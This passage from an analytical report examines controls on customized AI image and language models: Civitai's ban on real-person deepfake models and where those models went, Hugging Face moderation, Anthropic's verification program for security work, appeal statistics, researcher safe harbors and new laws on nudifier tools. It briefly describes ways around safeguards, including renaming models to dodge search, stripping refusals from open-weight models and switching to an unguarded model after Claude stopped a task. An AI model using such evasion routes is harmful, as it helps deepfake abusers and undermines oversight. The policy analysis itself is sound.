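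The researchers also went through 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face from two popular open-weight families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Judging by names and descriptions, just over 2,000 were for making images of identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total by a different method, using Civitai's own data. In January 2025, Civitai had 33,804 add-ons marked as depicting a "person of interest," about 15% of all those on the site. It therefore already had a way to find many of the models it would later ban.

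Civitai's terms prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context." In practice, this applied only to what visitors could see on the site. A model of an actress was allowed if its sample images showed her clothed, even though anyone could download it and make sexual images of her.

The rule also gave uploaders a reason to hide what their models were for, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some did. Of the "Celebrity" models, 4,998 also had the tag "sexy," but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw" (not safe for work). The researchers generated no images, and nobody can see what people do with a model at home, so it isn't known how many of the 14.9 million downloads led to sexual images.

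Civitai seems to have done better with a rule that covered a whole category. It banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for sexual images of children. It may have missed others with misleading descriptions, but it could clearly check uploads before publication.

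### From restricting uses to banning the models

| Date | What Civitai did | Models of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Blocked requests to its own image generator that combined celebrity names with sexual terms | Allowed |
| August 2024 | Banned paid requests for depictions of real people | Allowed |
| April 2025 | Stopped creators from earning money on real-person content and made it harder to find | Allowed |
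| May 2025 | Banned all models and images of real people | Removed |

The 2023 filter followed an investigation by 404 Media, a technology news site. It worked only on Civitai's own image generator, not on models that people downloaded.

Civitai meanwhile introduced "bounties," which encouraged people to make more of these models. Users could offer a virtual currency, bought with real money, as payment for a custom model or image. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that at least one early bounty targeted a private person with no significant online presence.

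*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. An AI model picked out those that seemed to involve real people, and a person checked each one. This left 323 requests, about 7% of the total, of which 289 involved women. Only 24 of these 323 were openly sexual. But 62% of all 4,847 requests asked for a LoRA, which the buyer could then use to make any number of images.

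Civitai was supposed to put a notice on requests for models of real people, stating that it permitted only work-safe images and noncommercial use. Ghosh and colleagues found that the notice was missing from 10 of the 24 openly sexual requests (41.7%, an imprecise figure because the sample is small) and from about 14% of the others. Even where the notice appeared, it could not prevent a buyer from using the finished model in ways Civitai prohibited.

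In August 2024 Civitai banned all requests for real people, but some were still on the site when the researchers wrote up their results. These may have been old requests that nobody had removed, but either way Civitai wasn't fully enforcing its ban.

Pressure from payment companies led to the broader ban. In April 2025 Civitai prohibited several kinds of extreme content and restricted real-person content, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes didn't satisfy its payment provider, and on May 20 Civitai announced that the provider had cut it off, leaving the site unable to take credit cards (Maiberg 2025, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media).

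Two days later, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing all models and images of real people, "regardless of context or rating." It called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners."

Civitai also cited new laws, including the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed on May 19. The Act prohibits knowingly publishing intimate images without consent and requires platforms to set up a process for removing them on request (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2025, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*). A model that can make such images is not itself an image, so the Act probably didn't require Civitai to go as far as it did. Pressure from payment companies seems to have been the more immediate reason for the ban.

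The ban made moderation simpler because Civitai's moderators no longer had to judge whether sample images were too suggestive, only whether a model depicted a real person. That is easy for a famous actress, but much harder for the woman in the 20 photographs. If the uploader gives her a made-up name, a moderator can't tell that she isn't an invented character. Maiberg points out that automated systems wouldn't be able to detect models of people who aren't well known.

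### Where the removed models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which used data from Wagner and Cetinic. The count from the end of 2024 was 34,439. At December's rate, users would have added about 12,000 more by late May, which would explain most of the difference.

Some users had already begun organizing an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai's trouble with its payment provider became public. But Civitai removed the models sooner than they expected. One person involved in the archive wrote that "many thousands" of models could no longer be backed up. On Telegram, a prolific maker of nonconsensual images complained that the removal had really affected them.

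Many users moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site, but this worked only briefly because Tensor.Art also depended on payment companies. In July 2025 it announced that it was "temporarily" restricting models for pornography and for depicting celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Other users uploaded copies to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found over 5,000 of the removed models by July 2025. The copies had generic names, so searching the site for an actress's name wouldn't turn up the model of her. To find it, people had to know about a separate index that linked the removed models to their copies.

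The share of models that moved to Hugging Face is better estimated by dividing 5,000 by the 50,000 deleted models, which gives 10%. Dividing by the roughly 35,000 models in the Hawkins study would give about 14%, but those models were on Civitai at the end of 2024. 404 Media worked from a list of models deleted in 2025, some of which didn't exist when Hawkins and colleagues collected their data.

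Even the 10% figure isn't a displacement rate, because it leaves out models that moved to Tensor.Art, private channels or people's own computers. 404 Media could find only the copies that the archivists had indexed, and the archivists were still uploading more at the time.

Counting files also treats every model as equally important. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models made up 0.3% of the models in the Hawkins study but had 1.43 million downloads, or 9.6% of the total. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, the 5,000 copies could account for much more than 10% of earlier downloads. But a file with a meaningless name on Hugging Face probably attracts far fewer new users than the original did on Civitai. To measure displacement properly, researchers would need to compare downloads across all the sites before and after the ban, and they would still miss copies that people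 share privately.

### How many banned models are still available

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) is the broadest survey since the ban. Its title is the researchers' term for an openly advertised image model tailored to a harmful service. They searched eight sites with 99 keywords, then used GPT-5 to classify each model's purpose from its name, description and sample images. They identified 23,947 harmful models as of May 2026. Two experts checked 500 of the classifications and found 90% correct.

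Wang and colleagues defined "harmful" broadly, counting any use that at least one of seven sites prohibits or restricts in its policies. About 76% of the models involved sex or nudity and 38% infringed intellectual property, for example by copying cartoon characters, with some models in both groups. Only 935, or 4%, were for depicting real people.

The ban did not necessarily reduce the number of such models from about 35,000 to 935. The study could find only models whose public descriptions revealed their purpose, and many of the copies on Hugging Face have no description. It also counted each version and copy of a model separately, and about 41% of the entries were models that sites had copied from one another, often to expand their own catalogs.

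One site in the study was an archive that publishes no content policy and links to files stored elsewhere. It listed 8,318 of the harmful models, including 997 that Civitai had banned. Those 997 are 11.99% of the harmful models on the archive and about 4% of all 23,947 in the study, though the paper's abstract gives the impression that 11.99% of all the harmful models had survived a ban. Neither percentage is the chance that a banned model survives, because calculating that would require knowing how many banned models had disappeared without leaving a copy.

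In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) report a much higher figure from 4chan, an anonymous forum. Between January and March 2026, they collected links to models from a board where people request sexual images. Nearly all of the sexual models came through one archive, and 63.0% of the models shared there had been deleted from their original site at least once. The percentage is high partly because people have more reason to use an archive when the original is gone. That is about 900 sexual models, close to the 997 in the other study, and both counts are minimums.

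Civitai tightened its rules on April 23, 2025. Wang and colleagues found that the archive added a large batch of harmful models from Civitai the next day. Adding so many in a single day looks more like a bulk copy by the archive than separate decisions by many developers, although the researchers suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers put their models.

The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This suggests that the April rules did little to discourage such uploads overall. The figures are weak evidence about the ban on depicting real people, which came late in May and affected only a small part of what the study counts.

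### What Hugging Face did next

Hugging Face did not respond when 404 Media asked what it planned to do about the 5,000 models, and it has not published any account of removing them. Later research suggests that it continued to store files for the archive. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files from the archive's harmful models to 942 repositories (project folders) on Hugging Face, which belonged to 424 accounts. Most of these models probably don't depict real people, so Hugging Face may still have removed some of the deepfake models.

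Its rules on such models are unclear. Hawkins and colleagues quote a policy that bans "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented," which seems to cover nearly all of them. In 2025, 404 Media found that the policy banned sexual content created without consent but did not explicitly prohibit models of real people.

Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports here too, but few people will report a file if they can't tell what it is. About 80% of the 942 repositories had no description or an empty one, and only 12% had the label that warns of adult content.

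Hugging Face could identify these models by their files instead of their descriptions. Civitai identifies each model by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so identical files have the same hash whatever their names. A journalist outside the company, working from a spreadsheet of deleted models that included their hashes, found over 5,000 copies. Hugging Face could compare the same list with every file it stores. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share hashes for this purpose.

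Matching file hashes would catch only exact copies, because even a slight change to a file changes its hash, so determined uploaders could get around it. But it would be an easy way to find thousands of models that another site has already reviewed. With only 424 uploaders, Hugging Face could also review each account individually.

### Whether people shared fewer deepfakes

Removing models is meant to reduce the number of sexual images that people make without consent. No study has isolated the effect of Civitai's ban on that number, but *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines two other events from the same weeks. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, closed about a week later after a service provider dropped it.

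Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked weekly activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They named 4chan but called the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they used a method called synthetic control. It predicts activity in a site's deepfake section from its other pornographic sections:

Predicted posts in week *t* = *w*₁ × (posts in section 1) + *w*₂ × (posts in section 2) + …

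The weights *w* are zero or positive and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the prediction matched the deepfake section as closely as possible before April 28. They took any later rise in posts above the prediction as the effect of the two events. As a check, they repeated the calculation for each other section as if it had been the one affected. The p-value is the share of sections whose activity departed from its prediction at least as sharply as the deepfake section's did.

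| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly difference from prediction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.04 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.04 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.02 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.02 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.54 |
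| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.17 |

Five of the seven measures rose more sharply than in any comparison section. 4chan had so few sections that the lowest possible p-value was 0.10. The researchers conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites instead of reducing it.

The results are good evidence against a large, general fall in sharing, but weaker evidence that the two events caused the increase. The method assumes that nothing else affected the deepfake sections differently from the rest. Better image and video generators would violate that assumption, because they make deepfakes easier to produce but change little about other kinds of pornography. On Website A, the increase began in March, before either event. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British one. 4chan was offline for part of April after an unrelated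 incident, which makes its figures harder to interpret.

The results for Website B are also less worrying than they look, because its "AI-generated" section can include invented people as well as real ones. There was no significant change in the "fakes" and "celebrities" sections, where real people are more likely to appear.

The study counts posts and requests, not models, so it can't show whether Civitai's ban worked. The ban took effect less than four weeks after the House vote, and sharing stayed high on these sites even though the largest public collection of deepfake models had just disappeared. Sharing might have risen further without the ban, and people still had the models they had already downloaded.

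The ban made deepfake models less visible. Before it, anyone could browse tens of thousands of them, with sample images, on Civitai, a popular site. The ban probably also reduced the supply, because archivists failed to save thousands of models and Civitai no longer rewarded people for making new ones. Whether the models reach fewer people is less certain, because nobody has published download counts for the archived copies, but casual users now have to know where to look. There is no good evidence yet that fewer women became victims.

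### Deepfakes that don't need a model of the victim

The ban also helps private individuals less than it helps celebrities, because making a deepfake no longer requires training a model on 20 photographs. Cui and colleagues report that current tools can make a sexual image or video from a single photograph, without any model of that person. Some commercial websites charge as little as $0.06 per image.

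Of the 24,105 sexual images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified on 4chan, 55.8% showed people who weren't celebrities. An AI system made that classification and was right for 88 of 100 test images, so the true share could be below half. Earlier studies found far fewer private individuals, but they mostly looked at sites where celebrities dominate. In 4chan data from the previous year, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that people often described the women in their requests as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

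About 60% of the sexual models shared on the 4chan board depicted a specific person, usually a female celebrity. The rest were for particular scenes or types of people, which the ban on models of real people doesn't cover.

In January 2025, one of the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai had a name advertising that it could "nudify" pictures. Wagner and Cetinic recorded 363,060 downloads, about 840 times the average for a "Celebrity" model. Removing that add-on might have done more for women whose pictures were altered with it than removing hundreds of models of actresses. It would also have been easier for moderators, who could tell its purpose from its name without having to identify anyone.

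## What the controls cost legitimate users, and who may decide

Civitai's ban covered every model of a real person, so it also applied to a performer who wanted to publish a model of herself. A rule can prevent a lot of misuse and still treat people like her unfairly, or come from someone who had no right to make it. Comparing the harm a rule prevents with the use it blocks doesn't settle whether the rule is fair or who may make it.

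### Four tests of a legitimate rule

Four questions help to judge whether a rule is legitimate:

- Could people know the rule before they built something?
- Does whoever enforces it treat similar cases alike?
- Can someone who disagrees with a decision get it reviewed?
- Did the rule come from someone with the authority to make it?

Withholding a feature does fairly well on these tests. When a provider leaves its newest model off the list of models customers can fine-tune, every customer sees the same list. The provider accuses nobody, so there is little to appeal, and a company can normally decide what it sells. But customers who lose a feature this way, as OpenAI's fine-tuning customers did, can't get it back by showing that they have behaved well.

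Downstream enforcement doesn't interfere with most customers, but the provider has to monitor all of them to find the few who break the rules. It then has to judge what someone was doing, sometimes from little more than a few messages or a file name. Rules that depend on a person's purpose are hard to write in advance, and two reviewers may apply them differently. Some mistakes are inevitable, so people need a way to appeal.

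Approval schemes have some of the drawbacks of both limiting customization and policing what users build, because the provider withholds a feature from everyone and then vets the people who ask for it.

### Uneven enforcement at Hugging Face

Hugging Face once removed a model without having any rule against it. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model Kilcher had trained on posts from one of the most hateful sections of the forum 4chan. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reports that three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but wrote that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people try it with a click. The staff later blocked access completely.

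Blocking the model may well have been right, but the site had no content policy for such a case, so Kilcher couldn't have checked beforehand whether it was allowed. Some people, such as researchers who build software to detect toxic speech, also had good reasons to want the model.

Hugging Face published a content policy that August, but it still set no standards for models. A fuller version in June 2023 added them. It restricted, among other things, content that "harms others," breaks any applicable law, or violates "an applicable License." The license rule meant that Hugging Face could end up enforcing rules written by any developer whose work had gone into a model.

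Hugging Face removed two of the AI models that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, including one named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a character people use to mock Xi. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a company co-founder said one of the two violated the underlying software's license, which barred making models for political purposes, and Hugging Face's own terms, which barred impersonating someone without consent. But 404 Media found models on the site that did essentially the same thing with the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president.

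The impersonation rule should have applied equally to both leaders. The license is also a poor basis, because an uploader would have had to read the terms of a component, which prohibit using the software for "religious and political activities," and guess that Hugging Face would enforce them. Gorwa and Veale point out that the site has no closed list of licenses it will enforce, and some contain very broad terms. The license for Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, prohibits harming "living beings in any way." A moderator applying that literally might have to decide whether a farmer can use the model for advice on pest control.

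It is also unclear who wanted the models removed. Hugging Face published a takedown request for one of them but blacked out parts of it. After journalists reported on the case, the company revealed more and attributed the request to the rights holder. It published no request for the other model. China had blocked Hugging Face shortly before 404 Media's report, which makes official pressure plausible but unproven.

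GitHub handled a similar case more openly. In 2021 Chinese authorities asked it to remove software that imitated Xi's voice, and GitHub published the full request. It apparently refused to remove the software worldwide, since much of it remained available in Europe. Outsiders could see who made the request and its legal basis, so they could at least debate GitHub's decision.

### Identity checks for security work

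A security tester whose model refuses to help can download an uncensored one. As an alternative, Anthropic lets approved customers use its hosted models with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
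| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems to test them | Organizations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users | None |

An individual has to show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must also provide their registration details and confirm that they have certain security measures. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence of its standing, such as a recognized accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm can instead qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or similar document.

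These requirements are demanding, but applicants can read them and prepare. Microsoft's announcement of gated fine-tuning for GPT-5, by comparison, included no criteria. Anthropic also gave applicants some idea in October of why it might refuse them, listing factors that included the nature of an organization's work, its legal environment, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. An honest firm can't do much about the country it is in, so two equally competent testers could get different decisions.

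The program is weaker on appeals. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't describe any independent review. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

The question of who should decide is hardest at the highest level, where Anthropic reviews every applicant in collaboration with the US government. A European company that tests power grids might therefore need approval from an American company, and perhaps from American officials, to use the best tool for the job. Anthropic has reason to be careful with a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but the people who depend on that European grid have no say in the decision.

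*Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by techtipsy, describes how a product engineer asked Claude to look for security problems in the engineer's own software. Claude found and fixed one, and then its safeguards stopped the work. The engineer read the program's requirements and objected to the wait, the identity check, the loss of any exemption from data retention, and the chance of being refused anyway. An open-weight model on European servers then confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

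Some of these complaints are weaker than they sound. The target for a basic application is two days, and an organization that already has a retention exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can keep it for internal work. But even two days is a long time when another model will help immediately. The engineer also argues that criminals can use models without safeguards, so they don't apply for permission. That argument holds only for attacks that an open-weight model is capable of carrying out.

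Anthropic's controls drove a legitimate user, the engineer, to another model. That model worked, so the engineer lost little, but Anthropic lost a customer and prevented no misuse. One angry blog post can't show how common this is, and Anthropic has not published how many applicants it approves or rejects.

### What providers learn about their customers

Applicants who pass an identity check still give up some privacy. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the contractor Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view the records when needed, such as to review an appeal. It promises not to train models on them and to share them outside this arrangement only when the law requires it. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that users objected anyway. These promises limit what the companies do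 with the data, but a breach could still expose it.

Customers who never show an ID are monitored too. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that check users' interactions with Claude in real time, several at once if necessary. This probably matters little to most people, but it matters more to a law firm with confidential contracts or a company with unpublished code. Members of the verification program must by default accept data retention and human review of automated flags.

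Nearly everyone therefore loses some privacy, although few are banned. A provider can reduce this loss by keeping less data, as Microsoft does when it records only the result of its check on fine-tuning data. But a provider that keeps no data can't review it when a customer appeals, and is less likely to spot a pattern that develops over months. Monitoring is more intrusive than data screening because it can cover anything the customer later types, while screening examines a file the customer chose to hand over for one purpose.

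### How many bans are reversed

Anthropic is unusual in publishing figures on appeals. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, and its earlier reports. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign group quoting Anthropic.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
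|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The totals include bans for reasons other than harmful use, such as creating an account in an unsupported country.

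The 42,000 reversals amount to about 0.4% of bans in the first half of 2026, but the true share of mistaken bans could be higher, because there was only one appeal for every 29 bans. If the other banned users had been innocent as often as those who appealed, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably much lower, because a paying customer who has lost access to their work has far more reason to appeal than someone who runs thousands of fake accounts.

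The European Commission reports that social media platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own systems, a larger share than Anthropic reverses. This doesn't show that Anthropic is more accurate, because the platforms' decisions include removals of single posts and Anthropic's reviewers might be stricter.

There seem to be no comparable figures for rejected training files, fine-tuned models that failed a safety test, or models removed from hosting sites. These decisions matter most to people who customize AI. Without the figures, neither a provider nor a customer such as Ayala, whose violence data Azure rejected, can show whether the provider's controls are fair.

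### The EU duty to give reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with part of this problem. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes someone's content or suspends their account for breaking the law or the service's terms must tell them the facts behind the decision, the law or term it is based on, whether software helped make it, and how to contest it. All but the smaller online platforms must also run a free complaints system, and users can take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

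A model-hosting site stores content that users upload, so these duties fit it reasonably well. According to a copy of Hugging Face's policy at ConductAtlas, users can go to a certified body if a complaint fails, but they may have trouble finding one that understands their dispute. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services the center covers, all social media: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube.

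The Act applies less clearly to hosted AI services. Anthropic considers only some features of Claude.ai to be covered by the Act. A customer whose fine-tuned model fails a safety test may therefore have no legal right to be told more than the name of a category.

Even where the Act applies, it mostly leaves companies to write the rules. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms, according to the European Commission. Under Article 17, an uploader whose Xi model is removed can demand to know which rule it broke, but the article doesn't require that rule to be reasonable. The rule could be a clause about political activities in a component's license.

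### Researchers who have to break the rules

Researchers usually have to break a provider's rules to find out whether its controls work. Much of the evidence on evasion comes from people who deliberately trained malicious models or asked chatbots for forbidden answers. A provider that bans everyone who does this will know less about its own weaknesses, and the public will know even less than the provider does.

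Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarizes a review of seven major AI developers, which found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers and that leading companies' terms prohibited much safety research. The reviewers also organized an open letter calling for protection, which more than 350 people signed in March 2024. One of them complained in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that companies offer no good justification or process when they suspend an account for good-faith research.

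*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow rules for responsible testing. The company could still suspend their accounts, which would also end the research. The paper therefore adds a technical safe harbor, which guarantees continued access to researchers who follow the company's guidelines.

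An attacker can claim to be a researcher. The paper suggests that a company could review projects in advance, or at least review a suspension when a researcher says it was unfair. Advance review gives the company more assurance but lets it choose its own critics. Review after a suspension is more open, but the suspension interrupts the work, and a real attacker can make the same claim. A third party such as a university could vouch for researchers, which would help with both problems but exclude people who work alone.

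Legal protection has improved since then. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organizations with people who find security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI testing. CyberScoop reports that it builds on a policy the US Department of Justice announced four years earlier, to stop bringing hacking charges against good-faith security researchers. The safe harbor is voluntary, so it protects researchers only at companies that adopt it.

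Protecting researchers would take providers little work compared with the other controls. A few hundred known researchers are easy to track, and most of them want to publish what they find. A researcher, unlike an applicant for security access, may also need to test the ordinary product with all its safeguards on, because that is what the public uses.

### Payment companies as rule-makers

Payment companies were the most effective rule-makers in the deepfake cases, ahead of hosting sites and governments. They pushed both Civitai and Tensor.Art into restricting models of real people, and 404 Media called payment processors "the ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online.

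There is a good case for using this leverage. The models had stayed up for two years under Civitai's own rules, and a payment company changed the site's incentives within weeks. The payment company could also apply the same standard to competing sites, so users couldn't move to another that took credit cards. Payment companies are also businesses, and it would be odd to make them process payments for something they find abhorrent or legally risky.

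However, they do badly on the four tests. Civitai lost its payment provider even after tightening its rules, which suggests it didn't know exactly what would satisfy the provider. A creator whose model disappeared could complain to Civitai, but Civitai couldn't restore the model without risking its ability to take payments. The creator had no relationship with the payment company and no obvious way to reach it.

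The restrictions also went beyond abuse. Tensor.Art limited pornographic models in general, as well as models of celebrities. Pornography featuring invented adults is legal in many countries, and nobody's consent is at stake. But a payment company worried about its reputation has little reason to distinguish such pornography from abuse, because it loses very little by refusing a lawful but embarrassing customer.

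A site can normally defend its rules on the grounds that people who dislike them can go elsewhere. That defense is much less convincing when the rules come from a few payment companies that serve nearly every site. Their decisions then apply almost everywhere, as laws do, but the public can't vote the companies out or read their reasons. The objection to this power would be weaker if the companies published their rules for AI models, gave sites a fixed time to comply, and heard appeals from sites they had dropped.

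Their power is also limited to sites that need card payments for this kind of content. Archivists could still keep copies of the removed models on Hugging Face.

### What the laws target

Laws can apply to a model's developer, a tool, an image, or how a platform makes decisions. A law's target matters more than its strictness, because a law that covers one of these may not cover the others.

| Law | Target | Main duty or offense |
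|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers, and people who modify a model very heavily | Documentation and copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Tools that make sexual images without consent or images of child abuse | No sale, supply or use in the EU |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill, as proposed in 2025 | Image generators made for child abuse images | Crime to make, possess or supply one |
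| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent, real or synthetic | Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Decisions to remove content or suspend accounts | Hosting services must give reasons |

#### People who modify a model

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI barely affect customization. EUbusiness reports that, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the rules cover models that can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ calculations to train. Someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if, as a rough threshold, the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

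Almost no customer will come near that threshold. Full fine-tuning takes about as much computation per token as the original training, so someone customizing a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to use about 5 trillion to reach it. A file of 1,000 examples with 1,000 tokens each is 5 million times too small. Stripping refusals from open-weight models also takes very little computation, so these rules don't apply to the people who do it. The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but the harm a modification can do depends little on how much computation it takes.

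#### Tools for making sexual images

The EU instead banned "nudifiers," tools that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material.

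Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the law if such images are the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. This second condition covers general-purpose image generators whose makers never intended them to make such images. A user breaks the law only by using a system in order to make such material.

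The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two, so a nudifier site that takes in €1 million a year could be fined at most €70,000. Losing access to the EU market could be a greater threat to such a site than the fine.

According to a version of the Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, Article 5's ban applies to open-source systems, but the Act's duties on users don't apply to people acting for "purely personal" reasons. Someone who trains a model on 20 photographs at home and keeps the images private would therefore probably not be covered, although other laws might apply.

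The ban also may not cover the add-on files that filled Civitai. The AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which normally needs something more, such as a user interface. A site that only stores an add-on file may therefore not be offering a system, though a site that runs the add-on for visitors is. Lawyers could dispute whether combining an ordinary image model with a small add-on counts as a significant modification. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

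Hugging Face may become an early test of whom regulators hold responsible when an uploader builds a tool and the site's computers run it. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that the Commission was examining the findings.

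Britain's approach is narrower. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for making, possessing or supplying an image generator optimized for child sexual abuse material. Because the proposed offense covers possession, it can apply to a file on a home computer that no company will ever see.

#### Images that people have already published

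The Take It Down Act doesn't restrict the tools. Since May 2026, it has required US platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The woman in the 20 photographs can request removal without knowing which model someone used or where they got it. But she has to find the image first, and people can still use the model to make more.

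The Act gives the person who posted an image no formal way to contest its removal. It protects platforms from lawsuits if they remove too much in good faith, but they risk action by the Federal Trade Commission if they remove too little. As a result, platforms will probably remove some lawful images. That mistake is more acceptable for intimate pictures than for political satire, because a platform can restore a wrongly removed picture, while a sexual deepfake left online for weeks may spread beyond anyone's control.

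### When a public ban settles the matter

On the day the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that the ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most of the sites seemed to rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings that ask users to confirm they have consent.

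The first day is too early to judge enforcement, but the test that accompanied the survey shows how hard it will be to collect evidence. To avoid undressing a real person, the journalists uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of someone who doesn't exist. No site rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. But the law protects identifiable people, so a site could claim that it would have blocked a photograph of a real person. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest giving regulators full access to how the sites process images, or letting testers use real photographs donated by volunteers. The second idea is a safe harbor much like the one AI researchers have asked for.

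The ban does settle whether anyone may offer such a tool. Before it, a hosting site that removed a nudifier was acting on its own preferences or its payment company's, and the developer could ask why this site objected when another didn't. Now every site in the EU can point to the same published rule. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services. Payment companies have used much the same leverage, but here a public authority is applying it under a law that elected representatives passed.

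This works for nudifiers because their purpose is usually plain from their design or advertising, and almost nobody has a legitimate need to undress an identifiable person without consent. The remaining disputes are about questions of fact that courts and regulators are used to answering, such as whether the person depicted agreed or whether the safeguards are good enough.

A ban would settle much less for an uncensored language model, which has legitimate uses as well as criminal ones. It would only move the argument from the company to the legislature. Lawmakers could more usefully decide who qualifies for access to dangerous capabilities and what evidence applicants must show. Anthropic would then check security testers against a public standard, and rejected applicants could complain to someone other than Anthropic.

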